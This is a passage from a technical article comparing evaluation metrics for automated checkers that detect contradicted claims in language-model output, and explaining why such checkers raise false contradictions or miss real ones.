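| F1 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
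| Accuracy | 94% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.795 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the recall on each label, which with two labels is the average of r and 1 − f. It is the only one of the common measures Opitz analysed that does not change with prevalence, so it is useful for comparing results from different test sets. However, it can be high even when precision is low. At 2% prevalence, the sensitive checker still scores higher on it, although that checker produces 490 false contradictions for every 180 real ones it finds.

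Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right measure for comparing how often different language models misbehave. In their example, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. One classifier finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while another finds 47 and raises 69. The second classifier scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. The first also preserves more of any real difference between two models' violation rates, because the measured difference equals the true one multiplied by r − f, the recall minus the false-alarm rate. But for a person who has to read every flag, 64 extra false alarms may outweigh the benefit of finding 16 more violations.

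Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons. In 75% of them, the classifier with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked a group of models, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 62% for F1. But they drew recall and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated classifiers were far worse than any a developer would consider. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be smaller or larger among realistic checkers.

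**The Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the checker's labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, favour it because a classifier must do well on all four cells of a two-label confusion matrix to score highly. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how it depends on prevalence:

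MCC = (r − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here q is the checker's contradiction rate. Chicco and colleagues accept that it might be best to ignore MCC if the prevalence in a test set is arbitrary, as it is when researchers choose how many errors to insert.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) objects that MCC rewards lopsided decisions. For instance, a checker with 86% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has the same r − f as the sensitive checker, but at 2% prevalence its MCC is 0.73 instead of 0.48 because it flags fewer claims. Its precision is also 64% instead of 27%, and most users would prefer it, so the objection is weaker than it sounds when contradictions are rare.

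**Precision-recall curves** show the precision at every level of recall as the threshold moves. They give more information than a single F1, but they also change with prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that the curve for random guesses is a flat line at the prevalence. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, found that no classifier can reach part of the graph, and that the size of this part depends only on prevalence. For example, a checker that finds every contradiction cannot have a precision below the prevalence. The minimum possible area under the curve therefore differs between test sets with different prevalence.

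Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate and does not change with prevalence. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare labels, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. If a test set mixes several kinds of answers, gains on error-prone topics could count for more than gains elsewhere. A drawback of the ROC area is that much of it can come from false-alarm rates too high to be acceptable in practice.

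**Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate**, such as 1%, leaves out those irrelevant parts of the curve and does not depend on prevalence. But it doesn't show how many flags are wrong. The strict checker has 60% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, yet at 2% prevalence 45% of its flags are false. Using this metric also requires a checker with adjustable scores and enough non-contradicted claims to measure the chosen rate.

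Every measure probably has such weaknesses. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, proved that some desirable properties cannot all hold at once. When there are few labels, Opitz suggests reporting the recall for each one, because those figures carry over best to other test sets. The false-alarm rate for the contradicted label is just as necessary, because precision at a new prevalence cannot be calculated without it.

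### The case for F1

In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) calls F1 unsuitable for most contexts. F1 does not count true negatives, which here are the claims that a checker correctly leaves unflagged. Collot and colleagues call this a fatal flaw for comparing models.

For people who read a checker's flags, it is reasonable that F1 leaves out the supported claims the checker handled correctly. They never see those thousands of claims, but they have to deal with each false contradiction. When F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.41 in the first example, the checker is no worse, but its flags are less useful. A reader who finds that three out of four are wrong may stop checking them. Balanced accuracy would not reflect this change, because it would stay at 0.925.

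F1 is therefore a sensible measure if contradicted claims are about as common in the test set as in the output of the system in use, or if the developer adjusts the score for the difference. Readers learn more from separate precision and recall figures, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, but a competition or a tuning procedure sometimes needs a single number.

F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit every user. F2, a common variant, gives recall more weight. At 2% prevalence, the strict checker has the higher F1 (0.57 versus 0.41), but the sensitive one has the higher F2 (0.61 versus 0.59). A legal team that needs to avoid missing contradictions might reasonably choose the sensitive checker, even though most of its flags would be false.

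## How well do checkers find contradictions in real model output?

Checkers tested on real model output have done much worse on contradicted claims than their overall accuracy suggests. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 had an F1 of only 0.45 on contradicted claims from a search chatbot. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.41 on contradicted claims for a group of small medical checkers. GPT-4 and the medical group were both at least 85% accurate overall.

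These scores may be low because contradictions were rare in both test sets, rather than because the checkers could not recognise them. Neither paper reports the precision and recall needed to tell. The best result in this section is an F1 of 0.83 on a dataset full of inserted errors, but a checker with the same error rates would score only about 0.49 if 6% of claims were contradicted.

### Scores for each label

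Yue and colleagues took their claims from New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. They wrote questions in 12 subject areas, took the first sentence that answered each question, and labelled by hand whether the cited web page supported it, which gave 242 examples. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 did very well on supported and neutral claims, but its F1 on contradicted claims was 0.45, about half as high. Adding three worked examples raised that score to 0.53 but lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 84.3%. Yue and colleagues warn that the results may be biased because New Bing ran on GPT-4.

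Other checkers did worse on the same claims. ChatGPT's F1 on contradictions was 0.21 without examples, and the best of ten fine-tuned models reached 0.44. All ten had their lowest F1 on the contradicted label. The rarity of contradictions cannot explain why GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as ChatGPT, because both labelled the same claims.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4.1's labels. They combined the three models' predictions, giving each model more weight on the labels it handled best. The ensemble's scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with human annotators. On some datasets, GPT-4o labelled many of the same claims differently.

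| Test | Checker | F1, supported | F1, neutral | F1, contradicted | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, no examples | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.45 | The researchers |
| Yue and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, three examples | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.53 | The researchers |
| Yue and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT, no examples | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.21 | The researchers |
| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Ensemble of three medical models | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.41 | GPT-4.1 |
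| Galimzianova and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.83 | Subject experts, mostly on altered claims |

The macro-F1 scores in *MedRAGChecker* do not match its per-label F1 scores. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.605 for the ensemble, but the ensemble's three per-label scores average 0.630. The figures for the three single models don't match either. The alternative definition of macro-F1 cannot explain the ensemble's figure because it never gives a result below the plain average.

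The mismatch affects a practical recommendation. Ji and colleagues advise developers who can run only one model to choose Med42-Llama3-8B, partly because it has the highest macro-F1, at 0.673. But its label scores average 0.574, compared with 0.591 for Med-Qwen2-7B. Med-Qwen2-7B also scores higher on contradicted claims, at 0.42 versus 0.27, and slightly outperforms the ensemble on them.

The much higher score in the last row comes from the 360 held-back claims of the SciHal competition. Galimzianova and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model already trained on NLI data, and it scored higher on the contradicted label than on any other. But most of these claims contained inserted errors, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model detects natural contradictions.

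The same kind of model also did worse on the competition's own test set. Its weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, was 0.58, compared with 0.75 on the 360 claims. A likely reason, given by Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, is that the test set contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had at first disagreed, while the training data also included claims on which they had agreed. Neither team reports F1 on contradicted claims for the test set.

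Testing on artificial contradictions can change which checker looks best. Yue and colleagues also built a simulated test set by replacing the correct answer with another one in either the claim or the source text. On the contradicted claims in this set, a fine-tuned T5 model had an F1 of 0.57 and GPT-4 had 0.23. On the New Bing claims, T5 scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.45.

### What high accuracy can hide

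RefChecker's benchmark is the largest of these test sets with human labels on unaltered model output, but Hu and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1 for most checkers. With retrieved passages as the source text, Mistral 7B with one example in its prompt was more accurate than GPT-4 (81.2% versus 76.7%) but had a much lower macro-F1 (0.42 versus 0.55). About 74% of the claims were supported, so a checker could have reached that accuracy by labelling every claim supported.

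The published figures imply that Mistral's average F1 on the two rarer labels, neutral and contradicted, was at most 0.21. Its three F1 scores must add up to 1.27. Given its accuracy, its F1 on supported claims was at least about 0.85, which leaves at most about 0.41 for the other two labels combined. The same calculation puts GPT-4's average between 0.33 and 0.43. GPT-4 was clearly better at the rarer labels, but these figures don't show how well it did on contradicted claims alone.

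An earlier version of the RefChecker paper reports that Claude 2, when given retrieved passages, labelled 339 of the 436 neutral claims contradicted and only nine neutral. Even if it had found all of the roughly 440 real contradictions and never mislabelled a supported claim, its precision on the contradicted label would have been at most about 56%.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of the medical ensemble's performance. The ensemble's scores imply that roughly five in six claims in the test were neutral, so a checker that labelled every claim neutral would probably have come close to its 87.4% accuracy. If the accuracy and label scores are correct, about a third of the ensemble's errors were serious ones, in which it labelled a supported claim as contradicted or the reverse.

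### Precision and recall

Only Galimzianova and colleagues give enough detail for a full confusion matrix. The paper's axis labels seem swapped, because its counts match the reported precision and recall only if the rows are the true labels.

| True label | Checker: supported | Checker: neutral | Checker: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 106 | 13 | 15 | 134 |
| Neutral | 29 | 53 | 7 | 89 |
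| Contradicted | 17 | 7 | 113 | 137 |

For the contradicted label, the checker's precision was 84% and its recall was 82% (95% interval about 75% to 88%). It labelled 17 of the 24 contradictions it missed as supported, so a user would have had no warning about them. Of the 22 claims it wrongly labelled contradicted, 15 were supported.

GPT-4's published accuracy of 85.1% on 242 New Bing claims means 206 correct labels and 36 errors. Assuming that all the published scores come from one run, only one set of counts fits them. In that set, GPT-4 correctly identified nine contradictions and made 22 errors in which it either missed a contradiction or reported a false one.

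The scores alone do not show how those 22 errors were divided, but two other facts help:

- With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4 found 12 contradictions, so the test set has at least 12.
- The scores imply that GPT-4 confused supported and contradicted claims only seven times, counting both directions. Yue and colleagues write that checkers most often mistook contradictions for supported claims. If this was true of GPT-4, it mistook at most seven for supported and six for neutral, so it missed no more than 13.

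The test set would then contain between 12 and 22 contradictions, or 5% to 9% of its claims. With 12 contradictions, GPT-4's recall would be 75% and its precision 32%. With 22, its recall would be 41% and its precision 50%. In either case, at least half of the claims it labeled contradicted would be mislabeled.

With so few contradictions, F1 is very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 0.28 to 0.64 without examples and 0.36 to 0.70 with them. The rise from 0.45 to 0.53 could therefore be due to chance.

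### How much of the low F1 could rarity explain?

The rarity of contradicted claims could alone produce scores this low. The fine-tuned DeBERTa labelled 22 of the 223 non-contradicted claims as contradicted, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its results would change with the share of contradicted claims as follows.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 on contradicted claims |
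|---|---|---|
| 38% (as in the test) | 84% | 0.83 |
| 13% | 56% | 0.66 |
| 6% | 35% | 0.49 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.25 |

At 6% prevalence, this checker's F1 would be close to GPT-4's on New Bing. With natural contradictions, it might be lower still.

The same calculation also works in reverse for GPT-4. If a third of the New Bing claims had been contradicted and GPT-4's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on whether the test set has 22 or 12 contradictions. The rarity of contradicted claims therefore explains some of the F1 gap between this label and the other two, but probably not all of it. The rest of the gap could be small or large, and a confusion matrix would show its size.

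The published scores don't show how much of the medical ensemble's low F1 of 0.41 is due to contradictions being rare. The ensemble may have found only 26% of contradictions and raised no false alarms. Rarity would then explain none of the low score, because F1 would be the same at any prevalence. Alternatively, the ensemble may have found every contradiction, but only 26% of the claims it labeled contradicted actually were. In that case, its F1 would be around 0.9 if a third of the claims were contradicted, so rarity would explain nearly all of the low score. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes.

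RefChecker used the same checkers in all three of its settings, so the settings can be compared. Contradicted and neutral claims were both rarest when the source was a clean text. If rarity were the main influence on macro-F1, scores should have been lowest in that setting.

| Checker | Macro-F1, from memory (25% contradicted) | Macro-F1, retrieved passages (13%) | Macro-F1, clean text (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
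| GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| AlignScore | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 and the two small models, AlignScore and RoBERTa-NLI, scored higher with clean texts than with retrieved passages, and so did ten of the 15 checkers that Hu and colleagues tested. Something other than rarity must have made retrieved passages harder to check against. But macro-F1 combines all three labels, so the difficulty may have affected neutral claims more than contradicted ones.

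### Do newer models do better?

The GPT-4 results on New Bing come from a version released in March 2023, and the RefChecker results from 2023 models, so neither shows how well current models find contradictions. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT on the same claims.

On SciHal's 2025 test set, large general models did worse than small specialised ones. Schopf and colleagues won the competition with three fine-tuned models that voted on each label, scoring a weighted F1 of 0.60. GPT-4o scored 0.43 with only a prompt, even though the team took the majority answer from ten runs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.49, and asking it to split each claim into smaller parts lowered this to 0.44.

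The large models were not necessarily worse at comparing texts. Schopf and colleagues found similar claims with different labels in the data, especially among neutral and contradicted claims. Fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits from the training examples, while the prompted models had only the written definitions. Weighted F1 also doesn't show how any of these models did on the contradicted label.

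*MedRAGChecker* is more recent, but its checkers are small models and GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for their main test. The paper also compares two versions of the checker with human labels, on 86 claims where the versions gave different verdicts. One version used only the retrieved text, and the other also used a medical database. The reported agreement with the human labels is 63.4% for the first and 69.8% for the second. These figures cannot both be right, because at most one version can match the human label on each claim, so the two rates should add up to no more than 100%.

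None of these studies reports how well the strongest models of 2026 detect contradicted claims in unaltered model output with human labels. GPT-4's score of 0.45 dates from 2023 and is based on at most a few dozen contradictions, so it is not a reliable estimate for a checker built on a current model.

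## Why do checkers report contradictions that are not there?

False contradictions usually start with a real difference between the claim and the source text, such as a different number, date or name. The checker treats the difference as a conflict even though the claim and the source could both be true. Many checkers learned to do this from their training data. Checkers also report false contradictions when they use knowledge from outside the source text, when they are given long lists of passages, or when context is missing.

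### Two texts conflict only if they describe the same thing

In 2008, de Marneffe and colleagues built a contradiction detector around the requirement that both sentences be about the same thing. In one of their examples, the first sentence says that Pluto's moon is about 25 miles in diameter, and the second says that Titan has a diameter of 5,100 km. The diameters differ because the sentences describe different moons. A program that only tests for entailment can ignore this, since the first sentence doesn't support the second in any case, but a program that looks for contradictions has to recognise that there are two moons.

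A filter first removed sentence pairs that seemed to describe different events. One part of the filter checked whether the main word of the second sentence, usually its verb, had a counterpart in the first, and the other checked whether enough noun phrases matched. The detector then searched the remaining pairs for mismatches such as opposite words, negation and different numbers. The table shows the results on the RTE3 development set, with counts that fit the published percentages.

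| Filter | Precision | Recall | Pairs flagged | Real contradictions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 32.9% | 49 | 27 |
| Main word | 61.4% | 32.9% | 44 | 27 |
| Main word and noun phrases | 61.9% | 31.7% | 42 | 26 |

The full filter removed six of the 22 false contradictions and lost one real one. The sample is small, and the researchers developed the system on the same kind of data. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning report in *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts* that precision was only 23% on the RTE3 test set, where 47 of the 61 flagged pairs were false contradictions.

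The filter also missed some cases that require knowledge of the world. One text described a bombing near Beiji that killed five Iraqi soldiers on a Friday, and the other described gunmen killing three near Adhaim on a Saturday. Such attacks were frequent at the time, so the texts probably described two events and did not contradict each other. But two texts that place President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington do contradict each other, because it happened only once.

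Two texts about the same subject may describe different aspects of it, so a difference between them is not necessarily a contradiction. For example, the detector found a mismatch between a 32% rise in Nike's profit and a 12% rise in its US orders. It also looked for pairs of sentences with the same verb and subject but different objects, or the same verb and object but different subjects. On the development sets, only 55% of such pairs were contradictions. A tunnel connects only two places, so naming a different endpoint is a contradiction, but many organisations can buy food, so naming a different buyer is not necessarily one. Structural clues of this kind caused 36 of the 47 false contradictions on the test set.

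Later classifiers made similar mistakes. *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (2022), a study of German texts, describes a model that found a contradiction between the statement that demonstrators were struggling with smoke and fog and the statement that police were using tear gas on them.

 The same model also found a contradiction between two favourable customer comments, one praising a shop's products and the other its service.

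Some current prompts explicitly require more than a shared topic for a contradiction. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the instructions for building test data allow a conflict label only if two documents give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same subject.

### How training turns difference into contradiction

Bowman and colleagues had to decide how to apply this requirement when they created SNLI, the large NLI dataset built from photo captions. They considered two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they may describe different boats.

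If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only sweeping general statements can contradict each other. If they always assume it, even "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because a single event cannot be both.

Bowman and colleagues reduced the ambiguity about whether two sentences describe the same thing by having workers write each new caption about the same photo as the original. If the original caption mentioned a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that any other caption meant the same dog. This made the labels more consistent, but it also turned many ordinary differences into contradictions. For example, all five annotators agreed that "A man is driving down a lonely road" contradicts a caption about a black race car starting up in front of a crowd. In a news archive, those sentences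 would almost certainly describe different cars.

A classifier trained on such pairs never has to determine whether two texts belong together, because they always do. Even in neutral pairs, the texts are closely related. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) quotes a neutral pair from MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. Both sentences in the pair are about students benefiting from the reader's generosity. The classifier therefore learns to label a claim neutral if it adds something to the scene and contradictory if it describes a different scene. In a RAG system, however, many retrieved passages are about something other than the claim's subject.

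### Tests with unrelated text

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy RAG* that bart-large-mnli, a widely available NLI classifier, gives unrelated text a contradiction probability of about 0.99, the same as it gives real contradictions. They give this as their reason for scoring answers by entailment alone.

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested the problem more systematically. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, retrieved Wikipedia passages for each, and ran an NLI classifier on each claim paired with every sentence in its passages. The classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, apparently the same one that RefChecker offers as a checker. They then drew a random sample of pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page and the classifier had labelled the claim entailed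 or contradicted.

The researchers labelled 1,143 of these pairs by hand. Only 66 were contradictions and 37 were entailments, while 905 were neutral. The other 135 were ambiguous because it was unclear whether the claim and the sentence referred to the same thing. RoBERTa labelled one of the neutral pairs a contradiction. The claim in that pair was that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the sentence reported possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place.

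Chen and colleagues then trained another model, T5-large, on different NLI datasets and tested it on these pairs. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model from 2023, with eight examples in its prompt. The published percentages fit the following counts for the 1,008 unambiguous pairs.

| Model and training data | Real contradictions found (of 66) | False contradictions (of 942 other pairs) | Precision |
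|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, SNLI only | 62 | 676 (72%) | 8% |
| T5-large, MNLI only | 62 | 506 (54%) | 11% |
| T5-large, ANLI only | 60 | 255 (27%) | 19% |
| T5-large, five datasets | 61 | 326 (35%) | 16% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 (7%) | 37% |

These false-alarm rates are higher than a user would see in practice, because the sample contains only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled entailed or contradicted. The comparison between rows is more informative. The model trained only on SNLI, where each pair describes a single photo, raised more than twice as many false alarms as the one trained only on ANLI. Chen and colleagues note that ANLI's annotators were arguably the least bound by the shared-context assumption, but caution that the datasets also differ in other ways.

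A second experiment gives better evidence that the training data is partly responsible. Chen and colleagues removed entailed and contradicted training pairs whose sentences had few words in common, because annotators had probably given such pairs those labels only by assuming a shared context. They then rebalanced the labels and retrained the model on what remained of the five datasets. The retrained model reported 220 false contradictions, down from 326, and found 56 real ones, down from 61. It still made many errors, so either the word-overlap rule missed many problematic pairs or the training data is only part of the cause.

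A model that scores well on a standard NLI test can still report contradictions that are not there. T5-base had an F1 of 0.82 on contradictions in MNLI's validation set, while T5-large, a larger model trained on the same dataset, had an F1 of 0.20 on the Wikipedia pairs. Much of the difference arises because contradictions are rare among the Wikipedia pairs. But even if they made up a third of the pairs, as in a balanced dataset, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.62.

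Large language models are better at recognising text that has nothing to do with a claim. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the first sentence in 279 pairs with an unrelated mathematical statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four language models correctly labelled essentially all the resulting pairs neutral. But a retrieved passage is a harder test because it usually shares a topic and several names with the claim.

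Classifiers can also pick up cues from the claim's wording alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) examined ten datasets for patterns that would let a model predict the label without seeing the first sentence of each pair. If contradicted claims in the training data often contain "not" or "nobody", for example, a checker may learn to treat those words as signs of a contradiction. The experiments with unrelated text do not show how many false contradictions come from such words.

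### Knowledge from outside the source text

Checkers sometimes rely on what they learned in training. Hu and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 did this. It had the worst results of the main checkers they tested. It recognised only 226 of the 2,622 neutral claims in RefChecker's benchmark and labelled 1,830 of them as contradicted.

| Source text | Neutral claims | Labelled supported | Labelled neutral | Labelled contradicted |
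|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraph, answers from memory | 1,818 | 313 | 201 | 1,304 (72%) |
| Retrieved passages | 436 | 88 | 9 | 339 (78%) |
| Clean text | 368 | 165 | 16 | 187 (51%) |
| All | 2,622 | 566 | 226 | 1,830 (70%) |

To test their explanation, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo hide the subject or object of each claim wherever it appeared in the source text. A checker that relied on the text alone should then label the claim neutral. With clean source texts and answers written by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 labelled only 13% of claims neutral, while it labelled 61% supported and 26% contradicted. GPT-4 did better, with 56% neutral, 37% supported and 6% contradicted.

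This suggests that both models filled in hidden facts from memory, but it doesn't fully explain Claude 2's errors on neutral claims. When facts were hidden, most of its errors were "supported" labels, but it labelled most neutral claims "contradicted". Claude 2 may have judged many of those claims false, or it may have treated a claim's absence from the source text as a conflict. RoBERTa-NLI, a much smaller model, also labelled about 22% of the claims with hidden facts "contradicted", so memory is unlikely to be the only cause of such errors.

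Newer models still have trouble with neutral claims, though probably less than Claude 2 did. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested language models on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark with separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. When the evidence was insufficient, the models chose the correct label 69% of the time. The other 31% includes claims they labelled supported or conflicting as well as refuted, so the rate of false contradictions must be below 31%. Claude 2's 9% comes from a different benchmark, but the gap between 9% and 69% is large enough to suggest real progress.

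It is less clear how much of the remaining error comes from outside knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) examined cases where GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about an answer, and found that GPT-4o sometimes favoured its own knowledge over the reference it was supposed to use. The paper suggests the problem could be worse with GPT-5.2, but bases this on how the model handled conflicting information in other tasks, not on its performance as a judge. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), earlier research had not systematically studied judge models whose own knowledge conflicts with a reference answer.

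Connecting a checker to an outside database does not necessarily help, because an incomplete database can produce false contradictions of its own.

### More passages give more chances for error

A RAG system may retrieve ten passages for a question. If the checker compares a claim with each one separately, and a single conflict is enough for the contradicted label, every passage is another opportunity for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of f per passage and n independent passages, the rate for the claim is

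1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction 2% of the time when it compares a claim with one passage, the rate for ten passages is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. The next table shows the resulting precision if 6% of claims are contradicted and the checker finds 90% of them.

| Passages | False-alarm rate per claim | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 74% |
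| 5 | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 18% | 24% |
| 31 | 47% | 11% |

To keep the rate at 2% over ten passages, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% on each.

Real passages are not independent. Several may repeat the same facts, and a claim that the checker misjudges against one passage may be misjudged against others too. If errors cluster in this way, the rate for ten passages is between 2% and 18%. Retrieving more text can also raise the rate per passage, f, as well as n, because the added passages may be less relevant and some classifiers mistake unrelated text for a contradiction.

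RefChecker treats a claim as supported if any passage supports it, even if other passages conflict with it. This rule protects supported claims from being falsely reported as contradicted. Suppose that one of ten passages supports a claim, and the checker misses that support 10% of the time. A false contradiction can then occur only when the checker misses the support, so its chance is around 2% rather than 18%. Neutral claims get no such protection, since no passage supports them.

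Prompted models often read all the passages at once, so the formula does not apply to them directly. But they don't always follow the rule for combining passages. In Xu's example, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models labelled the claim "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96, although the benchmark's label was "conflicting". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four current models chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time. Under RefChecker's rule, a "refuted" label would be a false contradiction whenever one of the passages fully supported the claim.

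### When support and contradiction come from different passages

HallDetect, a hallucination detector from 2026, shows how a scoring formula can make this problem worse. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide the source text into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. An NLI classifier compares the claim with each of them, and the claim's score is

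score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The support and contradiction probabilities can come from different passages. In an invented example, the claim is that the Harbour Museum opened in the 1960s. One passage says the museum opened in 1962, and the classifier assigns a support probability of 0.80. Another passage says the lighthouse next door opened in 1931, but the classifier misses the change of subject and assigns a contradiction probability of 0.85. The score is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05, even though the source text supports the claim.

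A score of zero or less for any claim is enough to flag the whole answer, so errors also add up across claims. Giri and colleagues observed that bart-large-mnli gave unrelated text a contradiction probability of 0.99. With such a classifier, a single unrelated passage would limit even a perfectly supported claim to a score of 0.01. HallDetect uses a different classifier, trained on a wider range of data, and its results are not nearly that bad.

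Claim-level checkers tend to flag too much. On a set of news summaries, HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the hallucinated answers, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but its precision was 58% to 64%. When the same classifier was applied once to each whole article and summary, its precision was 83% and its recall was 52%. On summaries of dialogues, HallDetect's precision was 21% to 22%.

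These figures count unsupported additions as hallucinations, so they do not measure false contradictions alone. The two methods also differ in several ways, including whether they split the answer into claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this and say they deliberately accepted modest precision in exchange for high recall in audits, where a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

The score also makes neutral claims hard to tell from contradicted ones. In an example with made-up probabilities, a summary of a transit plan adds that new stations will have underground parking, which the source never mentions. The highest probability of support is 0.06, and the highest probability of contradiction is 0.21, from a sentence about bus routes. The resulting score of −0.15 is negative, like that of a real contradiction in the same summary. A reader would need the separate probabilities to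 see that the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted.

### Claims that have lost their context

Sometimes the checker compares the texts correctly, but the extracted claim no longer means what the answer did, for example because the extractor dropped a date or time. If an answer states that 28 people had died by noon and the extractor keeps only "28 people died", an evening report of 50 deaths appears to contradict the claim.

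A checker can report a false contradiction when a condition is lost as the answer is split into claims. Suppose an answer correctly states that a museum is free for children under six. If the claim becomes "The museum is free", a source text that lists an adult ticket price contradicts it. The checker is then right to label the claim as contradicted, even though the original answer was correct.

Checkers can report false contradictions when the extractor copies sentences without replacing their pronouns. In an example from *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an answer compares two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and then says of the Stellar Pro, "Its body is made of titanium." The source text lists a titanium body for the Stellar Pro and an aluminium one for the Orbit Lite. A checker that is given only the last sentence could match "its" to the Orbit Lite and report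 a contradiction. HallDetect's extractor copies claims word for word, and Oukelmoun and colleagues name lost pronoun references as their system's main bottleneck and a source of spurious contradictions.

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of context by training and testing their checker with and without the preceding sentences of the answer. Removing those sentences lowered macro-F1 from 92.2 to 88.6 on summaries of council meetings. They chose sentences that depended on earlier ones, so the effect on ordinary answers would probably be smaller. The drop also includes the effect of all kinds of errors, not just false contradictions.

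Rewriting sentences so that they make sense alone did not clearly help other checkers. ClearCheck-8B, which checks each sentence separately, scored 68.4 on the original council-meeting sentences and 68.0 after GPT-5 had rewritten them, according to a chart in the paper. The paper's text gives the second score as 79.8, but the chart shows that value for a different checker. When Yin and colleagues counted an item as correct only if ClearCheck-8B was right on both versions, its score fell to 61.7. Rewriting therefore changed some verdicts, but it seems to have introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

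The source text can also lose context when systems cut long documents into passages. In one of the ambiguous pairs that Chen and colleagues found, the claim was that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the retrieved sentence said that "he" made his debut in 2009. RoBERTa labelled the pair contradicted, although the sentence did not show who "he" was. A better extractor would not have prevented this error, because the ambiguity was in the source text.

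## Why do checkers miss real contradictions?

Checkers miss contradictions most easily when a claim matches the source text in all but one detail, when the conflicting sentence is far from the matching one, or when recognizing the conflict takes some reasoning. Sometimes the checker never receives the conflicting text. A miss does more harm if the checker labels the claim supported, because the claim then reaches the user as verified. If the checker labels it neutral, the user still gets a warning, and a two-label system still flags the claim as not supported.

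### The same recall can hide different mistakes

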